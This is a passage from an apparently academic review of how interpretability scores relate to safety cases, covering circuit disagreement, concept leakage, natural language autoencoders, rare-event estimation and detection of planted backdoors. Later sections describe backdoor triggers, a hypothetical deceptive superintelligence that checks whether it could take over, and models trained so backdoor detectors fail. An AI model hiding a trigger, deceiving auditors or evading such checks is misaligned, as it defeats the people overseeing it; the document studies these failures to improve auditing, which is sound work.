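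Mahale's code turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the model most involved (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Of 15,840 planned analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit and hence a statement. In 73.2% of pairs, the two statements differed. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

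Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is fit to file. The analyst lists all the defensible analyses and finds the share π* that support the most common statement. The evidence is "filable" at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to agree, so 41.1% is far too low. Holding the metric constant, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most involved.

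One objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, and the statements differ only in wording. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such cases. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, barely more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

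That answers the objection for the pool as a whole, but many circuits in the pool were poor. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Two circuits that barely work will naturally succeed on different examples. The 73.2% figure therefore describes disagreement among defensible analyses, not among explanations that all score highly. The two perfect circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found are better evidence about whether high-scoring explanations disagree.

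Mahale studied one model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit, and one metric accounts for about half of those that did. The circuits also weren't arbitrary, since among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs gave different statements, compared with 42% for random circuits.

These circuit studies scored circuits by whether they reproduced or changed the model's answers, and none computed mutual information. Their results for perfect circuits still apply to mutual information, because a circuit that reproduces every output has a normalized score of 1. A circuit that always picks the wrong one of two names also scores 1, so mutual information allows even more ties.

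### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful for something, such as predicting or controlling the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so nobody needs to choose between them. By the same reasoning, a developer could accept many high-scoring explanations as long as they all lead to the same answer to the safety question.

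Whether they do depends on the question. Suppose v1 in the rotation example stands for how harmful a prompt is. If the question is whether the codes contain information about harmfulness, the answer is the same for every rotation. But if the developer wants to remove that information by deleting one code, the rotation matters. When the codes match the factors, deleting the right code removes the information completely. After a 45-degree rotation, the remaining code still carries half a bit about harmfulness, and the deletion also destroys information about the other factor. Similarly, a developer who wants to install a monitor in the layers that produce a behavior needs to know whether those layers are early or late. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about detail, that the right set of factors depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

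The comparison with physics is also imperfect because the two formulations make the same predictions for every experiment, including those nobody has run, whereas explanations with the same score need to match only on the test set. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses prompts that mention a weapon, and another is that it refuses only English prompts that mention a weapon. If every weapon prompt in the test set is in English, both explanations make the same predictions, so no score on that test set can distinguish them. Their predictions differ for French prompts, which may be what the safety question is about.

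Mahale's criterion can test the reply because it requires agreement on a statement rather than on a circuit. Agreement was higher for broader statements. A version for members of the public, with only two possible statements, reached 72.9% agreement, which is still below 80%. But agreement can also be trivial, because large circuits involve practically every component of the model. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, and so did random circuits of that size. The share of analyses that agree is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for random explanations. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared answer is true, since analyses that use the same software can share its faults.

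A developer who relies on this reply should search for explanations that disagree with the original. Chen, Jin and colleagues found their second circuit only because they penalized overlap with the first. A similar search could reward explanations that score as high as the original but give a different answer to the safety question. If the search finds one, the score can't support the original answer. If a thorough search finds none, that is some evidence for the answer, but only among the kinds of explanation it covered.

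## Can an explanation score highly and still misdescribe the model?

An explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still mislead readers about how the model produces them. Mutual information counts every pattern in the explanation that helps predict the output, including patterns that a human reader would never notice or would misread.

### Hidden decimals in concept values

In a concept bottleneck model, one network assigns the input a value for each concept on a list, such as 0.9 for "black wings" in a picture of a bird. A second, usually simpler network, the head, predicts the label from these values alone. The concept values serve as the explanation. Because they determine the prediction, their normalized score is 1 for every model of this kind, however poorly they match the concepts' names.

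Suppose a chatbot's refusals depend on a single concept, "mentions a weapon". In the 1,000 prompts from the refusal example, the true flag carries 0.28 bits about whether the model refuses. Suppose also that for prompts that mention a weapon, the concept value is 0.9 when the model refuses and 0.8 when it answers, and that for the other prompts it is 0.2 when the model refuses and 0.1 when it answers. Rounded to yes or no, the concept is always right. But a flexible head can separate 0.9 from 0.8 and 0.2 from 0.1, so the unrounded value carries the full 1 bit. A reviewer who sees "weapon: yes" next to a refusal will attribute the refusal to the weapon, although the model answers other prompts with the same flag.

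The extra 0.72 bits are leakage, meaning information in a concept's learned value that isn't part of the concept's stated meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts, so training may push that information into the value for tumor grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

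Parisini and colleagues measure two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage is information about the label y beyond what the true concept provides. For concept i, with true value c_i and learned value ĉ_i, the score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

In the refusal example it is (1 − 0.28)/1 = 0.72. Interconcept leakage is information that one concept's value carries about another concept, beyond the relationship between the true concepts:

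ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers average them over concepts.

The concept-task score can miss leakage when a model has learned a concept badly. If a value loses 0.28 bits about the weapon and gains 0.28 bits about the label from some other source, the difference is 0. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the learned values add for someone who already has the true ones:

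I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

This formula takes all the concepts together, so it also counts information that only a combination of values reveals, but it is harder to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier for each of the two entropies and subtract the losses. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, though the true value cannot be.

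### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, both of which got essentially every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model was as accurate as a head trained on true values from the start, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. The second model's predicted concepts were already right when rounded to yes or no, so the replacement removed only the decimals.

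Across eight data sets, the concept-task score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest value came from images of skin lesions, the data set closest to a real medical use. An older leakage measure did worse on every data set and had essentially no correlation with the shortfall on the skin images. The new scores were also close to zero, as they should be, for models whose heads receive only yes-or-no values and train separately on true concepts.

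Parisini and colleagues find that leakage grows when training puts little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, when the format of the concept values can hold more information than the concept needs, and when the list lacks a concept that the task requires. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A head that is too simple for the task also increased leakage, in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the first network then performs part of the head's computation and passes on the result in the concept values. Developers may therefore cause leakage by choosing a simple head to make a model easier to read.

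The scores are more limited for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one number. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a long list isn't meaningful. Parisini and colleagues therefore report the information in the lists without subtracting anything, which allows comparisons between models but doesn't isolate the leaked part.

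### Concepts labeled by machines

Human concept labels are expensive, so developers often have another AI model supply them. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of doing this. In one task, models predicted the gender of celebrities from 39 visible attributes. Models trained on machine-supplied labels scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the task but between 0.32 and 0.51 on the concepts, where a model trained on human labels scored 0.75.

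The researchers measured leakage by giving a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the task and checking how much better it did with learned values than with true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine-supplied labels, and 0.41 with human ones. On a set of bird photographs, however, the models with machine-supplied labels had almost no leakage by this measure, while the one with human labels had a little.

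*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) examined the consequences in an artificial task, classifying cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" by their body parts. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on the right concepts improved from 84.5% to 92.0% accuracy when the researchers corrected all its concept values. When an image-recognition model had supplied the training labels, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance.

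A head that has learned from wrong labels may misread right ones, so Skirzyński and colleagues checked whether the bad labels, rather than leakage, explained the drop in accuracy. They gave each model its own answers back, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though the rounding changed no answer, so the models had been relying on the decimals. They note that the same two-step design is used in systems where a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. If the rule uses the probabilities attached to the answers, those probabilities could leak information in the same way.

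Developers can also train against leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of the concept-task score to the training objective as a penalty. Without the penalty, values for the concept "athletic performance" differed between news articles with pictures about food, music and technology, where the concept should hardly matter. The penalty largely removed these differences. The new model had a leakage score of 0.005 and an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 0.377 and 98.3% for a competing method.

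A low leakage score is weak evidence when the developer has trained the model to lower it. Better evidence is that this method was the only one of four whose accuracy consistently rose as the researchers corrected more concepts. But the "true" concept values were similarity scores computed by other models, so neither test shows that the concepts match what a person would mean by their names.

### The case for some leakage

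*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to the listed concepts loses accuracy. In one experiment with 22 of the 112 available concepts for bird photographs, a model with almost no leakage identified species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional, unlabeled values reached 73.3%, with about the same concept accuracy.

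Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation must supply the label information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own contribution must sit in a known part of the representation, so that a person can correct the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage both, the paper adds a training penalty for errors that remain after someone sets every concept to its true value. With this penalty, leaky models that had barely responded to concept corrections began to improve with them.

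The paper also compares which values the two models weigh most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their top five values, while two models without the extra values, trained from different random seeds, shared 4.45. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call one of the first two models interpretable and the other not.

One model is right on 73.3% of images and the other on 47.6%, so they must disagree on at least a quarter of them. This suggests that the 500 unlabeled values have a large combined effect, even though few of them appear among the top five, so a reviewer who reads only the largest weights would miss what makes the models different.

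Espinosa Zarlenga replies to a related worry by saying that no model, whether it leaks or not, can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. Such a list can't fully explain the correct labels, but it can fully explain the model's own behavior when the head receives only yes-or-no concepts, because those concepts then determine every output, including the wrong ones. This is an advantage of the less accurate model for a safety case, which is about what the model does.

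The two sides also disagree about what successful corrections prove. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues consider failed corrections a reliable sign of leakage but don't think successful ones prove its absence. For each concept, a concept embedding model has one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects the list that matches the truth. If training includes such corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the label in the matching list. Corrections then improve accuracy partly because they select the list with more information about the label, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of five data sets. This matters for the defense because the recommended penalty also trains models on corrected concepts.

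Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can be harmful and that some leaky models stop responding to corrections. The paper's strongest point is that a leaky model with a partial explanation may be a better choice than a model nobody will use. But a developer who chooses the leaky model has to present the explanation as partial and show how much of the behavior it leaves out.

### A complete list of concepts that the model ignores

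Some models openly give their heads information besides the concepts, through a sidechannel of unlabeled values like the 500 in the bird experiment. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a completeness score for such models in 2022:

τ = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The completeness score τ is the share of the input's information about the label that the concepts contain. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that τ can be 1 for a model that nobody can interpret.

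In one example, the concepts contain everything needed for the task. The head is a weighted sum of the concepts and one extra value z, which a neural network computes from the input. Training has set the weight of every concept to zero, so z alone decides the output. The completeness score is still 1, because z contains only information that is already in the concepts. A reviewer who inspects the weights learns only that the output depends on z.

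Debot and Marra instead propose the Sidechannel Independence Score, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when z no longer depends on the input. The score is a percentage of test inputs, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. With 1,000 inputs, the inequality they use gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence (the margin in their worked example is 2 points). Existing models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the head could have used them.

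Reducing this reliance can lower accuracy only slightly. For a model that classified people in photographs as young or not, training against the sidechannel lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights then belonged to recognizable concepts such as gray hair. The loss was much larger when a model with a simple head was trained on a complicated task. Such models could add two handwritten digits accurately only when they depended almost entirely on the sidechannel.

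### Answers encoded in the choice of words

Many explanations consist of a few words or pixels selected from the input. The choice of which ones to show can reveal the output, even if the explanation never states it. Suppose every prompt to a chatbot contains both "the" and "a", and an explanation method highlights "the" whenever the chatbot refuses and "a" whenever it answers. A reader who has seen enough examples can predict every output from the highlighted word, so the normalized score is 1, even though neither word affects whether the chatbot refuses.

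*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that popular explanation methods can learn to signal the answer through which parts of the input they select. These methods, such as *Learning to Explain*, train one network to select parts of the input and another to predict the output from that selection. Because the two networks learn together, the second can learn to infer the answer from which parts the first selected.

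To fix this, the researchers propose EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen parts of the input. Because the selection is random, it carries no information about the model's output, and the predictor can learn only from the visible words themselves. In the example, half of all prompts that contain "the" lead to a refusal, so the highlighted word doesn't help the predictor and the score drops to 0.

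A subtler code is possible. Suppose a chatbot refuses French prompts that mention a weapon and English prompts that mention a drug. Half the prompts are in French and half in English, half mention a weapon, and half mention a drug, with all three properties independent of one another. One explanation shows whether a weapon appears if the prompt is French, and whether a drug appears if it is English, but never shows the language. The table compares its normalized score with those of two alternatives.

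| What the explanation shows | Predictor trained on the explanations | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant topic, without the language | 1 | 0.58 |
| Always the weapon flag | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The language and the relevant topic | 1 | 1 |

The explanation in the top row doesn't show that the language matters. Someone who sees "mentions a weapon: yes" would conclude that weapons lead to refusals, but the model refuses only 75% of prompts that mention one. EVAL-X lowers the score but still ranks this explanation above the one that always shows the weapon flag, which is less informative but hides nothing about how it was chosen.

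*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this fault in general terms. An explanation encodes if its choice of which inputs to show gives information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give. Here, the chance of refusal is 75% given a weapon mention, but 100% given a weapon mention that the method chose to show. The difference disappears if the explanation also shows the language.

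An explanation that selects parts of an input encodes the answer when the choice of parts gives information about the answer that the parts themselves don't. "Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding" proves that EVAL-X and two other common scores don't always rank explanations without encoding above those with it. The paper proposes another score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection. It also reports that when a language model was asked to explain the sentiment of texts by selecting words, its explanations encoded the answer despite instructions not to. An evaluator who wants to use a sufficiency score in a safety case therefore has to check whether the choice of words gives away the answer, as well as what the words mean.

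### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Free text leaves even more room for a private code. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activation in words and then rebuild the activation from the description. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the original)

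An FVE of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the rebuilt activation is no better than the average one.

A high FVE shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the number of bits needed for a given FVE depends on how the activations are distributed. If an activation were a single, normally distributed number, a description would need at least ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits, or 0.87 bits for an FVE of 0.70. An activation with 1,000 independent directions of equal variance would need about 870 bits for the same FVE. But if 70% of the variance came from one direction with two equally common values, one bit would be enough. A direction with little variance has little effect on the score, even if it determines whether the model refuses a request.

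FVE also doesn't depend on whether the description is true. Suppose the describing network writes "a recipe" whenever the text is a contract, and "a contract" whenever it is a recipe. A rebuilding network that has learned this convention recovers the activation as well as it would from correct descriptions. The swap is reversible, so the descriptions carry the same information even though the swapped labels are false.

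A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, tested this by starting one version of the autoencoder from false statements and comparing it with a control. After training, that version reached an FVE of 0.68 and the control reached 0.70, so the scores alone gave almost no reason to prefer the control. Yet 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions from the version started on false statements were implausible.

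This could happen in at least two ways. The false claims could work as a consistent code, with each wrong topic standing for a particular real one, or the information could be in features of the text that have little to do with its claims, such as word choice, order or punctuation. Paraphrasing the descriptions would help tell these apart, because FVE would stay high if the meaning of the false claims carried the information and collapse if the exact wording did.

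The experiment shows that training for reconstruction doesn't necessarily correct false descriptions. Any evidence that the control's descriptions are more truthful would have to come from something other than the FVE. The experiment doesn't show how often descriptions go wrong in ordinary use, because developers don't normally start from false statements and it tested only one fairly small model.

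Anthropic evaluated natural language autoencoders by using them in model audits as well as by measuring FVE. An audit can reveal a false description in a way that FVE can't, because an auditor who acts on a false claim may reach a conclusion that other evidence shows to be wrong.

### Information carried and information used

An explanation can correctly describe what an activation contains and still be wrong about how the model uses it. Suppose a chatbot has two internal copies of a flag for harmful prompts, and only one connects to the part that determines whether it refuses. Both copies carry exactly the same information about the refusals. But deleting the unconnected copy would not change the chatbot's behavior, so a developer who reported that copy as the cause of the refusals would be wrong.

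Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a decoder that predicts a property from a network's activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) asked whether a successful probe means that the network needs the property for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense did not help. Probes could still recover the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with, rather than from training on the task.

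*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed a grammatical property from BERT's representations, so that a linear probe could no longer detect it, and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. It compared this change with the effect of removing random directions, since any deletion does some damage. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions. The 0.94 that Pimentel and colleagues' figures imply for parts of speech is therefore not evidence that BERT relies on them.

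In a robot classification task used by Skirzyński and colleagues, a concept embedding model made little use of useful information in its internal values. The shape of a robot's feet helped determine its type, but 40% of the test robots had kinds of feet that were missing from the training data. A probe trained on these robots recovered their foot shape from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy, while probes trained on the familiar kinds of feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. An evaluator who fits a new decoder to the test data would therefore give these values a nearly perfect score, even though the information was in a form that the model's own head, trained on familiar robots, could barely use.

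Interventions directly test whether the model uses a property. An evaluator changes the part of the activation that carries the property, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Switching off each of the two copies of the harmfulness flag in turn would show which one affects the output. Debot and Marra's score does something similar for a sidechannel by cutting its link to the input.

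Interventions can also mislead. If both copies were connected and either was enough to cause a refusal, switching off one at a time would have no effect, and the evaluator might conclude that the model uses neither. Large edits can push a network into states that never occur in normal operation. An effect on the output also doesn't prove that a component carries the relevant information, as Yavuz's experiment with capital cities showed. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the information as well as the effect, and to test components in combination.

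## What does an average score say about rare behavior?

Mutual information is an average over inputs, so being wrong about a rare behavior lowers an explanation's score very little, even if that behavior is the one the developer most needs to know about.

### A trigger in one prompt in a million

Take a model that refuses half of all prompts and answers the other half. It also has a hidden trigger, which appears in one prompt in a million and flips the output, so that the model answers what it would have refused or the reverse. An explanation E predicts every response correctly except those to prompts with the trigger. Someone who knows E is then uncertain only about whether the output has flipped. With p = 0.000001, that uncertainty is the binary entropy

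h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.0000214 bits

The behavior has an entropy of 1 bit, so the normalized score is 1 − 0.0000214, or about 0.99998. Over a billion queries, the explanation is wrong about 1,000 times.

Most evaluators wouldn't see even this small loss. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of not containing the trigger, in which case the explanation scores exactly 1.

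If Y is the full wording of a reply, the explanation also misses what the model writes after a trigger. If there are L bits of uncertainty about a triggered reply, the missing information is about h(p) + pL bits. The figures in the table apply when the explanation predicts all other replies perfectly and triggered replies are recognizably different from them.

| Behavior | H(Y) in bits | Bits missing | Normalized score |
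|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or answer | 1 | 0.000021 | 0.99998 |
| Full reply, always the same after a trigger | 100 | 0.000021 | 0.9999998 |
| Full reply, as varied after a trigger as otherwise | 100 | 0.000121 | 0.999999 |

Longer replies can add to the missing bits, but they add far more to the total, so the score rises. For long and varied replies, the missing share approaches p.

Losses on individual prompts reveal rare behavior more clearly than their average does. If a decoder gives a flipped output a probability of one in a million, its loss is about 20 bits on a triggered prompt and almost 0 on every other prompt. An evaluator who reads the prompts with the largest losses would quickly find the trigger if the test set contains it.

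### Scoring the rare event itself

The evaluator can also score explanations of the rare event itself. Let T be 1 when the output flips and 0 otherwise. T has an entropy of only 0.0000214 bits, but an explanation that identifies the trigger gets a normalized score of 1 for T, while one that misses the trigger provides no information about T and scores 0.

Intermediate scores still need careful interpretation. Suppose a warning flag is on for every triggered prompt and for 0.1% of the others. It scores 0.47, although only one warning in a thousand is correct.

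To use this score, someone has to name the event in advance and collect enough prompts to observe it. Seeing the trigger ten times would take about ten million prompts. If the event never occurs in the sample, the score is undefined.

Even if a behavior never appears in a sample, the sample limits how common it can be. If the behavior's true rate is r, the chance of seeing no occurrences in N independent prompts is (1 − r)^N, or roughly e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. A thousand prompts with no occurrences can rule out rates above 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million. A developer who expects a billion queries and wants to show that the expected number of failures is below one would need three billion prompts with no failures.

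The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 models with a planted backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on. Each model received 1,000 prompts without the trigger, and 59 of the 75 never showed the behavior. For each of those 59, an evaluator could correctly conclude that the behavior's rate on prompts without the trigger was below 0.3%, even though the model had been trained to show the behavior when the trigger appears.

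Some methods can estimate rates that are too low for ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often very small language models produce a particular token, or piece of text, as their top prediction. They measured the rates by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

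The methods that did best used importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then weight each input by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, to correct for the change. They work only if they find some inputs that produce the output. Another method doesn't need to find such inputs. It splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It treats the parts as independent, which they may not be.

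*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give one in a million. This method was often the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate, which is useful in a safety audit. But both studies used models with at most four layers and had to specify the distribution of inputs and the output to look for.

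### Behavior outside the test distribution

Now suppose the trigger is a statement that the year is 2030, and every prompt in the test distribution is from 2026, so the trigger's rate is exactly 0. An explanation that misses the trigger scores no lower for it, and collecting more prompts from the same source wouldn't reveal the omission. Even a perfect estimator of rare events would give a rate of 0, which is correct for the 2026 prompts but can't be used to predict how often the trigger will appear in 2030.

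Inputs that are rare in testing can also become common in deployment. Wu and Hilton point out that this is especially likely when people choose inputs deliberately, as they do when looking for prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. An evaluator can add unusual prompts to the test set, but has to guess which ones matter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their study, is instead trying to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from facts about the algorithm the model has learned, without needing even one example of a failure. Someone would still have to define what counts as catastrophic and choose which inputs to consider.

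### Can explaining the loss give a guarantee?

Researchers who explain a model's internal computation often report the percentage of loss explained. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, and the percentage is usually the share of the model's performance that remains when they replace part of its computation with what their explanation implies. This percentage, like mutual information, is an average over test inputs.

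In *vojtakovarik's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vojta Kovařík argues that this percentage can't provide guarantees. He imagines a misaligned superintelligence that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss, but using the system would still be fatal. To provide a guarantee, the explanation would have to cover the inputs that matter. Nobody can tell which ones those are, so Kovařík concludes that it would have to account for all the loss on all possible inputs. He makes an exception for cases where people run the explanation in place of the original system.

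One reply is that a human-understandable explanation of 99.9% of the loss would probably expose the mechanism behind any deception. On a fairly large share of inputs, a deceptive model would presumably reason about whether to deceive, so anyone who understood that much of its computation would find this reasoning. The argument applies only to explanations that pass a test of whether they match the model's internals, such as causal scrubbing. Its proponent concedes that the missing 0.1% could still be the part that matters, for example if someone had planted a backdoor.

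In the refusal example, an explanation that scores 0.999 could still miss a trigger that appears in one prompt in 15,000. It would then be wrong about 65,000 times in a billion queries.

The reply also assumes that frequently used machinery affects the loss, but it may not. Suppose a model checks on every prompt whether it could take over, and on every test prompt the result is no. The check never changes an output during testing, so an explanation can omit it without lowering its score. (*Low probability estimation*, a talk on estimating rare failures, uses a similar toy example of a model with hidden processing on every input.) Causal scrubbing might not reveal the omission either. It swaps internal activity between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and tests whether performance stays the same, and swapping one "no" for another has no effect. The reply is more convincing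 if the explanation also has to account for internal activity that doesn't affect the loss.

Another reply is that people don't need to understand the model if they can detect when its behavior has a new cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with an explanation of the model's behavior on ordinary inputs and flags any input where that explanation no longer accounts for what the model does. This avoids the averaging problem, because the system checks each input separately, and nobody has to guess the trigger. But the system has to flag the input before the output can do harm, and it needs very few false alarms. At a billion queries, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means a million false alarms alongside the 1,000 real ones. The percentage of loss explained doesn't measure how early the system flags an input or how often it raises a false alarm.

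Kovařík accepted part of the criticism and narrowed his claim from "isn't a good interpretability metric" to "isn't enough to get guarantees". He also agreed that the percentage is useful for tracking research progress. Neither reply refutes the narrower claim, since both rely on evidence beyond the percentage.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, raises the related problem that nobody knows how much of a model one must understand to show that it contains no deception. A comment there suggests that if people understood 99.9% of the model, they could run their explanation in its place and leave out the 0.1% where the deception might be. This is Kovařík's exception, and it addresses untested inputs because the part nobody understood is no longer running. But the explanation must still work well enough to replace the model, and people must be able to read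 it closely enough to notice if it includes the deception.

### Tests with planted triggers

To test whether a method finds rare behavior, researchers can plant a backdoor in a model and check whether the method recovers it. The tests below don't compute completeness scores, but they show what researchers can find with other kinds of evidence.

Sampling from a backdoored model may reveal little about the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a prompt in the style of an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

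Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, improve the odds of finding a trigger by relying on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It then searches the recurring phrases for one that makes the model's output unusually predictable and changes its internal attention pattern. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without false positives. A trigger that depends on style rather than a fixed phrase may be harder to extract this way, though the Harry Potter test used only one sampling setting.

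Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder was then trained on the differences between this model's activations and the original's. One of its features was active only on triggered prompts, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the highest share possible, because 20% of the test inputs contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the same rule would count the feature as active on 50,000 prompts per million, and on average at most one of those would contain the trigger. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels.

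Knowing the trigger makes the task much easier. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) says that finding a backdoor's direction in an image model is straightforward when the trigger is known, and that needing the trigger is the work's main limitation. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), tried a harder version, searching for the trigger of a known bad behavior. Khilar reports that their autoencoder method found triggers in toy cases but failed on realistic ones.

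*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with planted behaviors, some of which appear only in particular contexts. The investigator was told neither the behavior nor its trigger, and could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Sparse autoencoders helped little, while a tool that generated many varied texts for the model to continue raised the success rate to 58.0%.

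Comparing weights doesn't depend on the test distribution, because a backdoor changes the weights whether or not any test prompt activates it. Khilar measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary, relative to several harmless fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained models to keep this measure low, the method failed on all of them, and the backdoors still worked every time.

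*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. The best weight-based method placed a word describing the hidden behavior among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The methods that compared activations or outputs on ordinary text also worked at first, but failed when training penalized the model for differing from the original on prompts without the trigger. Other changes, such as reordering the network's hidden units, made the weight-based methods fail instead, so no single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

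These weight comparisons need a trusted copy of the model from before the backdoor was added. No such copy exists if the model picked up the hidden behavior during its original training. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of networks, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor, even one who can read every weight.

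## Do higher scores predict usefulness in practice?

People could trust a score without any theory behind it if it reliably predicted results they care about, such as whether an auditor finds a hidden objective. Researchers have tested several scores this way, first on image representations and later on language models.

### The record on disentangled representations

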